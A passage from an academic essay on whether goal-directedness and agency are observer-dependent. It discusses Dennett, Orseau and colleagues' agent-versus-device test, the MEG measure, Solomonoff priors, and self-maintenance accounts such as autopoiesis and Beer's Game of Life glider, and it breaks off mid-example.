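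Several real patterns can exist in the same data. In Dennett's example, Jones and Brown bet on what comes next in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors. Brown uses a complicated one and makes fewer errors, because it predicts some of what Jones treats as noise. But Jones calculates faster and places more bets, so both get rich. Suppose they are interpreting a woman called Ella. They agree about most of her beliefs but sometimes make opposite predictions, even about serious matters, and neither does better in the long run. Dennett concluded that no deeper fact would then determine which of them has described her real beliefs, and that the choice of pattern is "up to the observer".

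This concession is limited, because Jones and Brown can choose between two patterns that both exist, but they can't create one by choosing it. Dennett contrasts them with astrologers, who see many patterns but have never got rich by betting on them. McAllister, in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, similarly calls a pattern "neither entirely of the world nor entirely of the knower". Abel and colleagues regard the usefulness of a goal description as another commitment in a reference frame. They are right that someone has to decide what the description should be useful for, but once someone has specified the data and the description, how much shorter the description is than the data doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

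### Agents against devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's test into a calculation. They describe a system in two ways. A *device* is a rule that gives the next output from the inputs and outputs so far. An *agent* is a goal together with a planner, which works out the best action for reaching that goal. They combine many devices into a mixture, which is a weighted average of their predictions, and do the same for agents. Let $M_d$ and $M_g$ be the probabilities that the device mixture and the agent mixture give to the outputs that actually occurred. If the two start with equal odds, Bayes' rule gives

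$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{record}) = \frac{M_g}{M_d + M_g}.$$

Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat on a "knife edge" between device and agent, since "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. Under their formulas, the result can depend on how many possible goals are considered. Suppose the room gains a degree at each step when the boiler is on and loses one when it is off, so that it alternates between 19.5 and 20.5 degrees. A thermostat set to 20 takes 100 readings, half of them cold, and always follows its rule. The device mixture covers every possible response to cold and to warmth, and gives this record a probability of $(1/51)^2$, or 1 in 2,601. The agent mixture covers every level of reliability and every temperature on a list of possible goals. With five temperatures on the list, it gives the record a probability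 of about $1/5 \times 1/101$, or 1 in 505, and the probability that the thermostat is an agent is 84%. With 100 temperatures on the list, that probability falls to 20% for the same behaviour.

Orseau and colleagues ran their own trials by moving a triangle around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. A device responds to its last move and to what is in front of it (a wall, an empty cell or one of the balloons). There are 24 such situations with four possible moves in each, which gives about $3 \times 10^{14}$ possible rules. An agent aims for one of the balloons and takes a best move except in some fraction of steps, with every fraction from 0 to 1 treated as equally likely. The score is the negative log likelihood, $-\ln M$, so lower is better. A gap of 7 corresponds to odds of about 1,100 to 1.

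| Path | Device score | Agent score | More probable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Following the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |
| Changing balloons on the way, if goals may switch | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
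| Changing balloons on the way, if goals may not switch | 64.49 | 92.14 | Device |

Most of these results match what a person watching would say, and the third is encouraging because the method still classifies a clumsy agent as an agent. The result for the random path is less convincing. The method gives it a 92% probability of being a device, but assigning each of the four moves a probability of 1/4 at every step would score about 138.6, which is better than either mixture. The "device" label therefore means only that the device mixture predicted the path slightly better than the agent mixture did. On the circling path, the agent mixture also does worse than uniform guessing, which would score 34.7.

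The comparison is also slightly uneven, because Orseau and colleagues let their agents plan with a full map of the grid, while their devices see only one cell ahead. A device that knew its position could store the best move for each square and match the agent's path, though it would need a longer rule. Their list of four goals also leaves out avoiding walls, which they note one might be tempted to attribute to the wall-follower. The trial therefore shows that the wall-follower isn't heading for a balloon, but leaves open whether some other goal would explain its behavior.

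The last two rows of the table describe the same path, in which the triangle sets off toward one balloon but turns toward another before reaching the first. If an agent must keep the same goal throughout, this looks like very poor planning, and the odds are about a trillion to one that the triangle is a device. Under a *switching prior*, which gives an agent at step $t$ a probability of $1/(t+1)$ of changing its goal, the odds are about 700 trillion to one that the triangle is an agent.

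Two observers with different priors could therefore be almost certain of opposite answers. But they could settle the disagreement by including both kinds of agent in the mixture with equal weight. This adds at most $\ln 2$, or 0.69, to the better of the two agent scores, giving about 31, which is still far better than the device score. The observer who ruled out switching left out a good explanation, and that observer's interests don't make the omission correct.

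Each change of goal raises the score, so allowing more switches doesn't make every path count as an agent's. Around step 20, a switch adds about 4.4, whereas guessing one of four moves adds only 1.4. An agent that changed its goal at every step would be a worse explanation than random movement. The short list of goals matters more than this penalty. McGregor and colleagues present their proof that every deterministic system is uniquely optimal for some goal as a challenge to this approach. The trials avoid the problem because the only possible goals are four balloons.

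### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues compare a goal with random guessing instead of with devices. They call their measure *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. It starts with a utility function $\mathcal{U}$. For each average utility that is possible, they find the policy that achieves it while otherwise being as random as possible. These policies serve as models of agents with the same goal and different levels of competence. The score of the actual policy $\pi$ is how much better the best of these models predicts it than uniform guessing does:

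$$\text{MEG}_{\mathcal{U}}(\pi) = \max_{\pi^{\text{maxent}}} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi^{\text{maxent}}(D \mid \text{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|\text{dom}(D)|}\right)\right].$$

Here $D$ is a decision, $\text{Pa}_D$ is what the decision depends on, and $|\text{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and walks toward it 80% of the time. The utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. A model mouse walks toward the cheese with probability $e^{\beta}/(e^{\beta} + e^{-\beta})$, where $\beta$ represents how rational it is. The best prediction comes from $\beta = \ln 2$, which makes this probability 0.8. The score is then

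$$0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 + \ln 2 = -0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.$$

A mouse that always finds the cheese scores $\ln 2$, or 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always turns left gets the cheese half the time, so no model of a cheese-seeker predicts it better than a coin toss does. But the same mouse gets the maximum score if the utility function rewards turning left.

| Mouse | Scored on getting cheese | Scored on turning left |
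| --- | --- | --- |
| Walks toward the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 |
| Always walks toward the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always walks away from the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always turns left | 0 | 0.69 |

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score when the goal concerns its own actions. They avoid this by scoring policies on other variables, such as the state of the world. This works when the target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, but excluding actions isn't always enough. If the target is where the mouse ends up, the mouse that always turns left scores 0.69 again, because its final position corresponds exactly to the way it turned.

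The third row of the table is similar to Armstrong and Mindermann's perverse planner. A mouse that always avoids cheese is as predictable from its effect on cheese as one that always finds it, so MEG gives them equal scores. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that the score could be made negative when a policy does worse than chance. The thermostat in the room that alternates between 19.5 and 20.5 degrees gets the full 0.69 when it is scored one decision at a time on keeping the room near 20. If someone replaces the boiler with a cooler, the thermostat makes the worst choice at every reading but still gets 0.69, or −0.69 with the correction. Either way, MEG detects a close connection between the switch and the temperature, but it doesn't show whether the thermostat is making a mistake.

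The score also can't always separate ends from means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision affects a distant outcome only through an intermediate one, it scores at least as high on the intermediate outcome, provided that any utility function over each outcome is allowed. A system that is goal-directed about next week must therefore also appear goal-directed about tomorrow. An investigator doesn't have to wait a week for evidence, but a high score for tomorrow doesn't show that tomorrow's outcome is the system's actual goal.

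### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but the squares between them are a cliff. At each step, wind has a 30% chance of pushing it an extra square up. The goal is worth 10 points, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1. They used MEG to score each policy against the actual reward and against the best-fitting reward that a small neural network could find.

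| Policy | Scored on the actual reward | Scored on the best-fitting reward found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimal, goal region of length 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, length 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, length 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, length 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| Random 10% of the time | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| Random 50% of the time | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| Random 90% of the time | 0.008 | 0.09 |

Enlarging the goal region makes the task easier, so more policies succeed and success is weaker evidence that a policy is aiming for that region. This is why the score on the actual reward falls, apart from a small rise at the end. The second column stays high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, so it looks strongly directed at a narrower goal than the one MacDermott and colleagues gave it.

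The 34.3 in the first row should be at least 37.8 if the network can represent the actual reward, because the best-fitting reward must fit at least as well as the actual one. It is lower because the search may not find the best reward, so 34.3 is only a lower bound.

The fall to 2.4 is more surprising, because a policy that is random only 10% of the time still makes the best move at nearly every step. A likely reason is that MEG's model agents make fewer mistakes where mistakes lose more reward, while this policy errs as often beside the cliff as anywhere else. Only models that hardly respond to the reward make mistakes this evenly, and they predict the rest of the policy's behaviour badly. Orseau and colleagues assume the same error rate everywhere, which would fit this policy much better. How goal-directed a system appears therefore depends partly on what kind of mistakes the investigator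 expects an agent to make.

MacDermott and colleagues describe two further limits. The first is that the score depends on the choice of variables. It may be misleadingly low if a system's goal involves something nobody measured, and dividing an outcome more finely can also change it. They therefore recommend treating MEG as the evidence that a particular set of variables provides, so that a low score doesn't rule out a goal. The second is that the score covers only situations that arise. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ and they then stay in different parts of the grid. Testing a system under interventions, as Kenton and colleagues do, might distinguish its real goals from those that coincide with them in familiar conditions, but MacDermott and colleagues leave this to future work.

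### What later critics and measures add

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. In a maze with no cheese, random wandering is as good a way to get cheese as any other, so MEG gives every mouse a score of 0. They interpret this as making all behaviour equally goal-directed. This objection is weak, because a score of 0 correctly indicates that the maze provides no evidence of a desire for cheese.

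Rajcic and Søgaard's argument about detail is better. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want cheese, or only that kind of cheese, or to stop being hungry, or to stop another mouse from eating it. An experimenter can separate any two of these goals by changing the maze, but there are always more possible goals. Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that MEG's causal diagrams assume a single agent. If two mice choose at the same time and each takes the other's choice into account, the diagram contains a loop and the standard calculation fails. Methods from game theory can handle such loops, but they need extra assumptions, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

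Looking inside a system may not reveal its goal. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, and trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that goals aren't directly encoded in the weights, because many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. The experiment is too small to show this in general, and another method might succeed.

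Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measurement reveals only the relation between a system and the framework used to model it. This supports frame-dependence but not the observer-dependence their title suggests, since anyone who chooses the same variables and utility function will calculate the same MEG.

Other recent measures compare a system's behaviour with a different standard. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares a system's performance with the best its abilities would allow, so a weak system that reaches that level counts as fully goal-directed. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) takes into account the system's beliefs about its surroundings as well as the facts. That would help with the thermostat connected to a cooler, if we could establish that the thermostat believes it is connected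 to a boiler.

### When the prior is universal

The trials with balloons depended on a short list of rules and goals. Orseau and colleagues also describe a version without a list. It includes every device that a computer program could specify and gives each a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the length of the program in bits. The idea comes from Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s. One can weight goals the same way. Since nobody has to decide which rules or goals to consider, this version seems to remove the observer.

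The length of a program, however, depends on the *reference machine*, the idealised computer that runs it. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) contrasts a natural machine, on which a string of zeros has a shorter program than some zeros followed by ones, with a "gruesome" machine on which the opposite is true. After seeing a few zeros, someone who uses the natural machine expects another zero, but someone who uses the gruesome one may not.

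The usual reply is that the difference fades as evidence accumulates. Any universal machine can imitate any other if it first runs a translation program of fixed length. As *Realism about the external world* (2026) states the result, if $\mathbf{M}_U$ and $\mathbf{M}_V$ are the priors for two machines, there are constants $c$ and $C$ greater than 0 such that, for every string $x$,

$$c\,\mathbf{M}_U(x) \le \mathbf{M}_V(x) \le C\,\mathbf{M}_U(x).$$

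The constants don't depend on the length of the string. Likewise, if a 1,000-bit program correctly describes a system, Solomonoff's method loses at most 1,000 bits of predictive accuracy compared with that program, however long the record is. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) concedes that for any continuation of a short record, there is a machine that predicts it. It recommends lengthening the record by putting existing knowledge, ideally all of science, in front of it.

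This reply works for predicting what a system will do next, but not for deciding whether it is an agent. Orseau and colleagues note that a universal mixture of devices includes programs that contain a planner. If the planner takes $c$ bits, then every agent is also a device whose program is only $c$ bits longer than its goal. It follows that

$$M_d \ge 2^{-c} M_g,$$

so the odds in favour of "agent" can never exceed $2^c$ to 1, however long one watches. There is a similar limit in the other direction, because Armstrong and Mindermann's trick of rewarding a system for following its own rule turns any deterministic device into an agent with a few extra instructions. If these take $k$ bits, and the mixture gives full weight to agents that never err, the odds in favour of "device" can't exceed $2^k$ to 1 either.

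More evidence stops helping once both mixtures predict the system well. The odds that the system is an agent then depend on $c$ and $k$, which are lengths of programs on the reference machine. In a language that has planning as a basic instruction, $c$ is tiny, so even a brilliant chess player would have only slightly better than even odds of being an agent. A constant that has no long-run effect on prediction can therefore determine whether a system counts as an agent.

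One response is to count computing time. Dennett gives an example in which time is nearly all that matters. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid turn on or off by a single rule about their neighbours, and in principle someone could build a chess-playing computer out of them. The rule and the starting pattern determine everything that follows. But calculating the computer's next move from them means following trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps, while someone who takes the intentional stance and treats the pattern as a chess player can often work out the likely move in their head.

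Orseau and colleagues accordingly consider the *speed prior*, which gives less weight to slow programs. This penalizes a device that contains a planner for the time it spends planning. But their framework doesn't penalize agents for planning time, and they warn that everything may then look like an agent. They suggest compensating by giving a goal of length $\ell$ a weight of $2^{-2\ell}$ instead of $2^{-\ell}$. For a 20-bit goal, this divides the weight by about a million and adds about 13.9 to the agent's score. A penalty of that size would have reversed the result for both paths that led to a balloon without a change of goal. They offer the figure only as an example, and the theory gives no reason to prefer it. They also mention a prior that would depend on the observer's computing power and background knowledge, which comes closer to observer-dependence than anything else in their method.

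Several researchers have tried to choose the machine on principle. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) proposes the universe, and measures the complexity of a message by the volume of the smallest physical machine that can compute it. It reports that Solomonoff had found an objective machine but rejected it because it contained no prior information, which he thought a predictor should have. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites a proof by Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter that any policy is optimal on some machine. It argues that a class of machines especially suitable for induction, if there is one, can't include every way of assigning the weights. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that everyone agree on one machine as a "Schelling point", a choice people converge on because each expects the others to make it.

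Such an agreement would give everyone the same answer, just as agreeing on the metre gives everyone the same lengths. It would work well for systems whose goal description is far shorter, or far quicker to use, than any mechanical one, since most reasonable choices of machine would probably lead to the same classification. The thermostat's two descriptions are about equally short, so a difference of a few bits between machines could determine whether it counts as an agent or a device.

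## Self-maintenance as a ground for boundaries and norms

A thermostat whose battery dies stays intact and works again once the battery is replaced, but a bacterium that stops working for long enough falls apart. The measures in the previous section ignore this because they depend only on what a system does. Barandiaran and colleagues base their definition of agency on this difference. If a system exists only because of its own activity, that activity could determine which processes belong to the system, and some outcomes would be failures for it even if nobody were watching. This account comes closer than any other to defining agency without an observer.

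### Autopoiesis

Jonas started from the fact that metabolism constantly replaces the matter in an organism. Unlike a rock, which persists by keeping the same matter, a cell persists only by staying active. He concluded of metabolism that "'To be' is its intrinsic goal".

In the early 1970s, the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela gave a similar idea a more technical form, which they called *autopoiesis*, or self-creation. Beer's *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis* describes an autopoietic system as a network of processes that produces components whose interactions keep the network going, and that builds and maintains its own boundary. In a cell, for example, chemical reactions produce the membrane, and the membrane keeps the molecules close enough to react.

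Each process in such a network depends on others in it, and these dependencies form loops. This is roughly what Maturana and Varela meant by *organisational closure*. A system can be closed in this sense and still take in what it needs from outside, as a cell takes in food. According to Tomczyk's *I Act Therefore I Live?* (2024), Varela later proposed "autonomy" as a broader term that also covers closed networks outside biochemistry. Closure of this kind is not enough for life. Steve Battle gives the example of a chemical explosion, in which the reaction feeds itself but nothing maintains a boundary with the surroundings.

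### The 2009 definition

Barandiaran and colleagues use Varela's broader notion, so their definition doesn't require a system to be alive or to manufacture its own parts. Slightly simplified, the definition is that a system S is an agent in a particular interaction with an environment E if and only if two conditions hold.

1. S is an open autonomous system.
   - S is a network of processes. Each process depends on at least one other process in the network and enables at least one other, and each would tend to run down or stop if it were isolated from the network.
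   - E consists of the processes outside S that can affect S and that S affects.
   - S can continue only under certain conditions, which its own organisation determines and which depend in turn on E.
2. S modulates the interaction adaptively.
   - To modulate the interaction is to change the constraints that govern how S and E affect each other.
   - A change is adaptive if it helps to maintain some of the processes that make up S.

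The definition doesn't use the words "goal", "action" or "perception", so it avoids the circularity that Barandiaran and colleagues found in earlier definitions. The network makes the system an individual, the conditions for its survival give it norms, and modulation makes it a source of action.

The requirement that processes run down in isolation is meant to capture how precarious living things are. Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, distinguish three kinds of fragility. A system is systemically fragile if the whole can disintegrate, processually fragile if its processes can't continue without each other, and thermodynamically fragile if it needs a supply of energy. The 2009 wording most directly concerns processual fragility.

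Taken literally, the definition of a network includes too much. For example, two bacteria on opposite sides of a pond would together count as one network, because every process in either bacterium depends on another process in the same bacterium and enables another. A stricter rule would require each process in a group to depend on every other, either directly or through a chain, and would make each group as large as this condition allows. The two bacteria would then be separate systems. Any diagram of processes and dependencies also divides into such groups in exactly one way, so nobody has to choose between different divisions. The rest of this section uses this stricter definition.

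### A protocell and a bacterium

A protocell is a simple precursor of a living cell. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, which restates and develops the 2009 account, illustrates one with three reactions:

$$A \to B + W, \qquad B \to C + M, \qquad C + F \to 2A.$$

Food molecules $F$ enter from outside and waste $W$ leaves. Each reaction needs a product of the one before it, and the third supplies the $A$ that the first needs. The second reaction produces the molecules $M$, which assemble into a membrane that encloses the reactions. Without the membrane, the other molecules would drift apart.

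The boundary follows from these dependencies. The three reactions and the assembly of the membrane all depend on one another, so they belong to the system. The food source doesn't belong to it, because it doesn't depend on the protocell. The waste doesn't belong either, because nothing in the network depends on it. This division matches the one we would draw by looking at the membrane, but we reached it without assuming that membranes are boundaries.

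The norms come from the same reactions. If food is plentiful and a fraction $s$ of the molecules complete the cycle before leaking out or breaking down, a stock of $n$ molecules of $A$ becomes $2sn$ after one cycle, because the third reaction turns one molecule of $C$ into two of $A$. If $s$ is less than 1/2, the stock shrinks with every cycle and the protocell eventually disintegrates. The requirement that $s$ be at least 1/2 is a viability condition that follows from the chemistry, not from anyone's preferences. Barandiaran also describes conditions on the membrane, which has to let food in fast enough to keep the reactions going but slowly enough to avoid bursting, and on the second reaction, which has to produce $M$ fast enough to replace the membrane molecules that decay.

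A protocell with a fixed membrane meets only the first condition for agency, because it doesn't modulate anything. Barandiaran suggests that it would begin to act if its membrane regulated the flow of food and waste in a way that kept the cell from bursting. A bacterium swimming toward sugar is a clearer case. It changes how often its flagella reverse direction, which on average takes it to places with more sugar. The sugar feeds the metabolism that powers its swimming.

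Viability conditions can also help with a problem that behaviour alone cannot solve. In 1969 the biologist Julius Adler reported that the bacterium *E. coli* is attracted to some chemicals that it can hardly metabolise. Someone who only watched it swim could say that it is seeking food and making a mistake, or that it is seeking those chemicals and succeeding. On the self-maintenance account it is making a mistake, because its internal workings show that the chemicals do little or nothing to keep it going.

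### Beer's glider

The reactions above are a sketch, and a living cell has far too many processes to list. Beer has therefore spent two decades studying a much simpler object, the glider in the Game of Life. In this game, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. A glider is a pattern of five cells that reappears one square further along the diagonal every four steps. Like an organism, it doesn't always consist of the same cells.

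In most models of living things, the modeller chooses the rule for when the system dies, such as a minimum concentration of some chemical. *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, by Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul, instead works out the conditions for a glider's survival from the glider's own organisation.

1. They treated each update of a cell as a process. It takes in the state of a three-by-three block and either turns the central cell on, turns it off or leaves it as it was.
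2. They linked two processes wherever the product of one forms part of the input to the other. The resulting network has 352 processes and 5,912 links. Of these processes, 32 depend on the others but enable none of them. They involve "waste" that the glider leaves behind, so they aren't part of the closed network.
3. They used the links to fit the processes together in space, like a jigsaw puzzle. This produced the 16 forms a glider can take: two shapes, each with a mirror image, facing in four directions.
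4. They worked out which surroundings turn one of these forms into another and which destroy the glider.

The calculation covers 78 cells, which include the glider, the cells that can affect it at the next step, and the cells that can affect those. These 78 cells have $2^{78}$ possible arrangements.

| What the arrangement contains | Number of arrangements |
| --- | --- |
| A central glider that survives the next step | 183,360,743,800,832 |
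| A central glider that perishes at the next step | 143,876,619,822,432,256 |
| No central glider | 302,231,310,843,676,727,443,456 |

Only about 1 in 786 arrangements that contain a glider let it survive even one step. These exact counts show that a system's viability conditions can follow from its organisation, without a modeller adding a rule about death.

But Beer and colleagues had to make choices. They counted any disruption of the glider's organisation as its destruction. If they had counted a glider that fell apart and immediately reassembled as having survived, the numbers would be different, and they concede that the result is "still partially observer dependent". Beer also had to decide when a glider is the same one as a moment earlier, and he counts it as the same if it lies entirely within the region that the earlier glider could have influenced. He chose the glider's boundary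 too, including 17 cells that are off along with the five that are on.

Someone also has to decide what pattern to look for. Gaul, in *Autopoiesis in RealLife Euclidean Automata*, extends the analysis to games with larger neighbourhoods and argues that one can't identify a self-maintaining pattern without already knowing how it behaves. If every example so far had broken up as soon as it formed, nobody could tell that the pattern could sustain itself. Gaul studied a square block of cells that can recover from some disturbances, and found that the number of steps to allow for recovery before declaring the block dead is partly arbitrary.

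The result is only frame-dependent, since anyone who makes the same choices will get the same three numbers, even though Beer and colleagues call it "observer dependent". A more practical limitation is that they don't yet know how to define a network of processes when space and time are continuous, as for a real cell.

The glider illustrates only the first half of the 2009 definition. It has a boundary and viability conditions, but no evident way of regulating its interaction with its surroundings to improve its chances of survival. Beer and colleagues point out that it can't detect the outermost of the 78 cells, although its survival may depend on them.

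### What gives a heart its function

The norms of a protocell resemble the functions that biologists attribute to organs. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. Philosophers have proposed several explanations of this difference, some of which require an observer.

Larry Wright, in *Functions* (1973), defined a thing's function by its history, as whatever it does that explains why it is there. The heart's function is to pump blood rather than to thump, because pumping explains why hearts exist. Christopher Boorse objected that a leak in a gas hose may persist because the gas knocks out the scientist who was about to fix it, yet knocking out the scientist is not the leak's function. Ruth Millikan, in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), avoided such cases by requiring a history of reproduction. Roughly, a heart has the function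 of pumping because earlier hearts pumped, and this helped to produce more creatures with hearts. Millikan's account also explains well how a thing can fail to perform its function. Most sperm never fertilise an egg, but fertilising one is still their function, because the few earlier sperm that did so are the reason there are sperm today.

*An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (2009), by Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno, defines function by the body's present organisation. A part has a function if it helps to maintain the system, the system helps to produce and maintain the part, and different parts contribute in different ways. The heart, for example, keeps the body alive by pumping blood, while the body supplies and repairs it. This theory of function fits best with the 2009 definition of agency.

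Robert Cummins, in *Functional Analysis* (1975), made functions relative to an explanation. The heart's function is to pump if we want to explain how the body circulates oxygen, but it may be to thump if we want to explain how the body provides doctors with diagnostic information. John Searle went further in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995). He accepted that hearts cause blood to move whether or not anyone knows it, but argued that anyone who calls this a function assumes that survival is valuable. On his view, if we thought the most important thing was to glorify God with thumping noises, the heart's function would be to thump.

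Cummins's functions are frame-dependent, because anyone explaining the same capacity can check whether the heart contributes to it. Searle's functions are observer-dependent in the strong sense. A defender of self-maintenance can reply to Searle that pumping and thumping differ regardless of our values. If the heart stopped pumping, the body that maintains it would die, but a silent heart that pumped equally well would do no harm.

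Searle could grant this and still ask why survival should be the standard, since an organism's death would count as a success if the standard were feeding worms. Barandiaran and colleagues would answer that an organism that doesn't survive is no longer there to have norms, so survival matters to the organism in a way that feeding worms does not. Normativity, as a condition on agency, requires only that behaviour can succeed or fail. A standard drawn from the organism's own organisation seems to be enough for that, even though it doesn't show that the organism morally ought to survive.

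In Donald Davidson's "Swampman" thought experiment (1987), lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and, by chance, turns it into an exact duplicate of a human being. The historical and organisational accounts differ on whether the duplicate's heart has a function.

| Account | Why pumping is an ordinary heart's function | The duplicate's heart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wright and Millikan | Pumping explains why there are hearts | Has no function yet |
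| Mossio and colleagues | Pumping maintains the body that maintains the heart | Has the function of pumping |
| Cummins | Pumping explains a capacity of the body | Has whatever function the explanation gives it |
| Searle | Observers value survival | Has whatever function observers assign |

Millikan accepted that such a duplicate would lack functions of this kind. Many people find that hard to believe, since a surgeon would treat the duplicate's heart like any other. The objection doesn't apply to self-maintenance, although the duplicate must exist at least briefly before its processes can sustain one another. As Barandiaran and colleagues put it, a frozen snapshot of a self-maintaining system shows only a dead organisation.

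The organisational account has more trouble explaining a heart that has stopped. If having a function means helping to maintain the body, a stopped heart seems to have no function to fail at. Barandiaran's description of the protocell, in which each part of the network "presupposes" that the others work at suitable rates, suggests an answer. The brain and kidneys still need blood at the usual rate for as long as they last, so the rest of the body still sets a standard that the heart isn't meeting.

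History doesn't remove the need for a frame either. Frogs snap at small dark moving things, which in the past were usually flies. Natural selection favoured frogs that caught flies, but those frogs also caught food and snapped at small dark things, and history alone doesn't obviously settle which description gives the goal. The historical account also gives a different answer for the thermostat. The thermostat's switch is there because such switches turn boilers on, so the thermostat has a norm, though one that comes from its makers.

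### Flames, storms and dams

A candle flame keeps itself going by melting wax, which vaporises and burns, producing the heat that melts more wax. Hurricanes also keep themselves going. Synthetic Zero's *Enactivism and the Origins of Life* (2016) points out that hurricanes and sand dunes both have a kind of individuality and can cease to exist, and recommends treating life as an extreme case of something common in nature. If so, a definition of agency based on self-maintenance may cover far more than its supporters want.

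Tomczyk reports a reply by the theoretical biologist Howard Pattee, who held that action requires a choice between alternatives, whereas a flame only goes through a sequence of states that physical laws determine. But a bacterium obeys the same laws. As Tomczyk notes, Pattee's reply presupposes a kind of causation beyond those laws.

Barandiaran's reply is more promising. He compares the protocell with Bénard cells, the rolling currents that form in a liquid heated from below. Such a current sustains itself, but all its molecules contribute in the same way, so it has only one part and one function. In a protocell, each kind of molecule does a different job. A protocell or bacterium can also control some of the conditions it depends on, whereas a tornado can do nothing to keep itself going when the weather changes. Barandiaran doesn't claim the line is sharp, and he places large rotating thunderstorms,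 and certain chemical spots that form and maintain themselves, somewhere in between because they have distinct parts but adapt very little.

The wording of the second half of the 2009 definition may not exclude flames, as it is meant to. A flame melts the wax that feeds it and draws in fresh air as the hot gas rises. Both effects change the conditions under which it burns and help it to continue. To exclude the flame, we need a further remark by Barandiaran and colleagues, that the system must *compensate* for departures from its norms. A flame cooled by a draught does not burn harder to make up for it. According to Tomczyk, Di Paolo treats self-production as all-or-nothing and adaptivity as a matter of degree, which would allow a system to maintain itself without being an agent.

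A beaver's dam raises a different difficulty. The dam creates a pond that protects the beaver from predators, and without the beaver's repairs it would eventually collapse. The dam and the beaver therefore sustain each other, so the definition seems to make the dam part of the beaver. Barandiaran and colleagues ask whether an agent should include features of its environment that depend on it in this way, but they don't answer the question. *The necessity of extended autopoiesis* (2019) accepts that an organism's network extends beyond its body. On this view, the body is one way the organism stays distinct from its surroundings, but it isn't the limit of the organism.

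Whether the dam belongs to the beaver also depends on how we define dependence. A beaver can do without a dam for a day, but perhaps not for a winter, so the answer changes with the timescale. A beaver without a pond might also survive but would be more likely to die, and someone has to decide how much more likely counts as dependence. Barandiaran and colleagues allow "dependence" to mean different things in different cases, which leaves these choices open.

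One reply is to take the timescale from the system itself, using how long its processes last without support. This works best when they all last about equally long, but a person's brain fails within minutes without blood, while the skeleton would hold together for years. Another reply is to try many timescales and thresholds and see which boundaries keep appearing. For a bacterium in a pond, a wide range of choices should lead to nearly the same boundary, because its internal processes rely on each other much more than the pond relies on them. The beaver's boundary changes much more with these choices. This makes individuality frame-dependent to a degree that varies with the system and that a researcher could measure.

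### Goals that do not help survival

If norms come from what a system needs to continue, Pacific salmon seem to fail when they swim upstream, spawn and die, and so do people when they smoke, climb dangerous mountains or go on hunger strike. Yet the salmon and the hunger striker may be doing exactly what they set out to do.

Barandiaran and colleagues reply that the network can consist of patterns of brain activity, social practices or habits instead of a metabolism. A habit sustains itself if acting on it strengthens the connections in the brain and body that produce it, and it fades if the person stops. A daily smoker, for example, smokes partly because of a craving that earlier cigarettes created, and each new cigarette maintains the craving. The habit has its own viability conditions, such as a supply of cigarettes and regular opportunities to smoke, and an agent may act to protect a habit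 just as it acts to protect its body. For a hunger striker, the threatened network may be a set of commitments that make up a political identity.

This extension makes the account much more plausible for people, but it also gives the same person several sets of norms. Lighting a cigarette, for example, succeeds by the norms of the smoking habit but fails by those of the lungs. Barandiaran and colleagues accept that most natural agents involve several levels of self-maintenance, but they give no rule for deciding which level an action belongs to. Even if each level is real, we have to specify one before we can say whether the action succeeded.

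A salmon spawns only once, so habit doesn't explain the norm that it should spawn. The historical account easily explains this norm, because salmon that spawned left descendants. A defender of self-maintenance could treat the whole lineage as the system that maintains itself, but then the individual salmon would no longer be the source of its own norm.

### The test without labels

Barandiaran and colleagues wanted a definition that would identify the agent and its norms even in a model whose variables have no labels. In the thermostat model $dx/dt = a(u - x) + by$, with $y = 1$ whenever $x < c$, it was unclear whether $c$ or $u$ was the goal. The 2009 definition implies that neither is. However far $x$ falls, $y$ switches back on, so nothing in the model can permanently break down. The model therefore contains no self-maintaining network, and so no agent.

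A small change gives a different result. Suppose the thermostat's electronics fail when the room is too cold, at a temperature $d$ that lies between $u$ and $c$. The rule becomes

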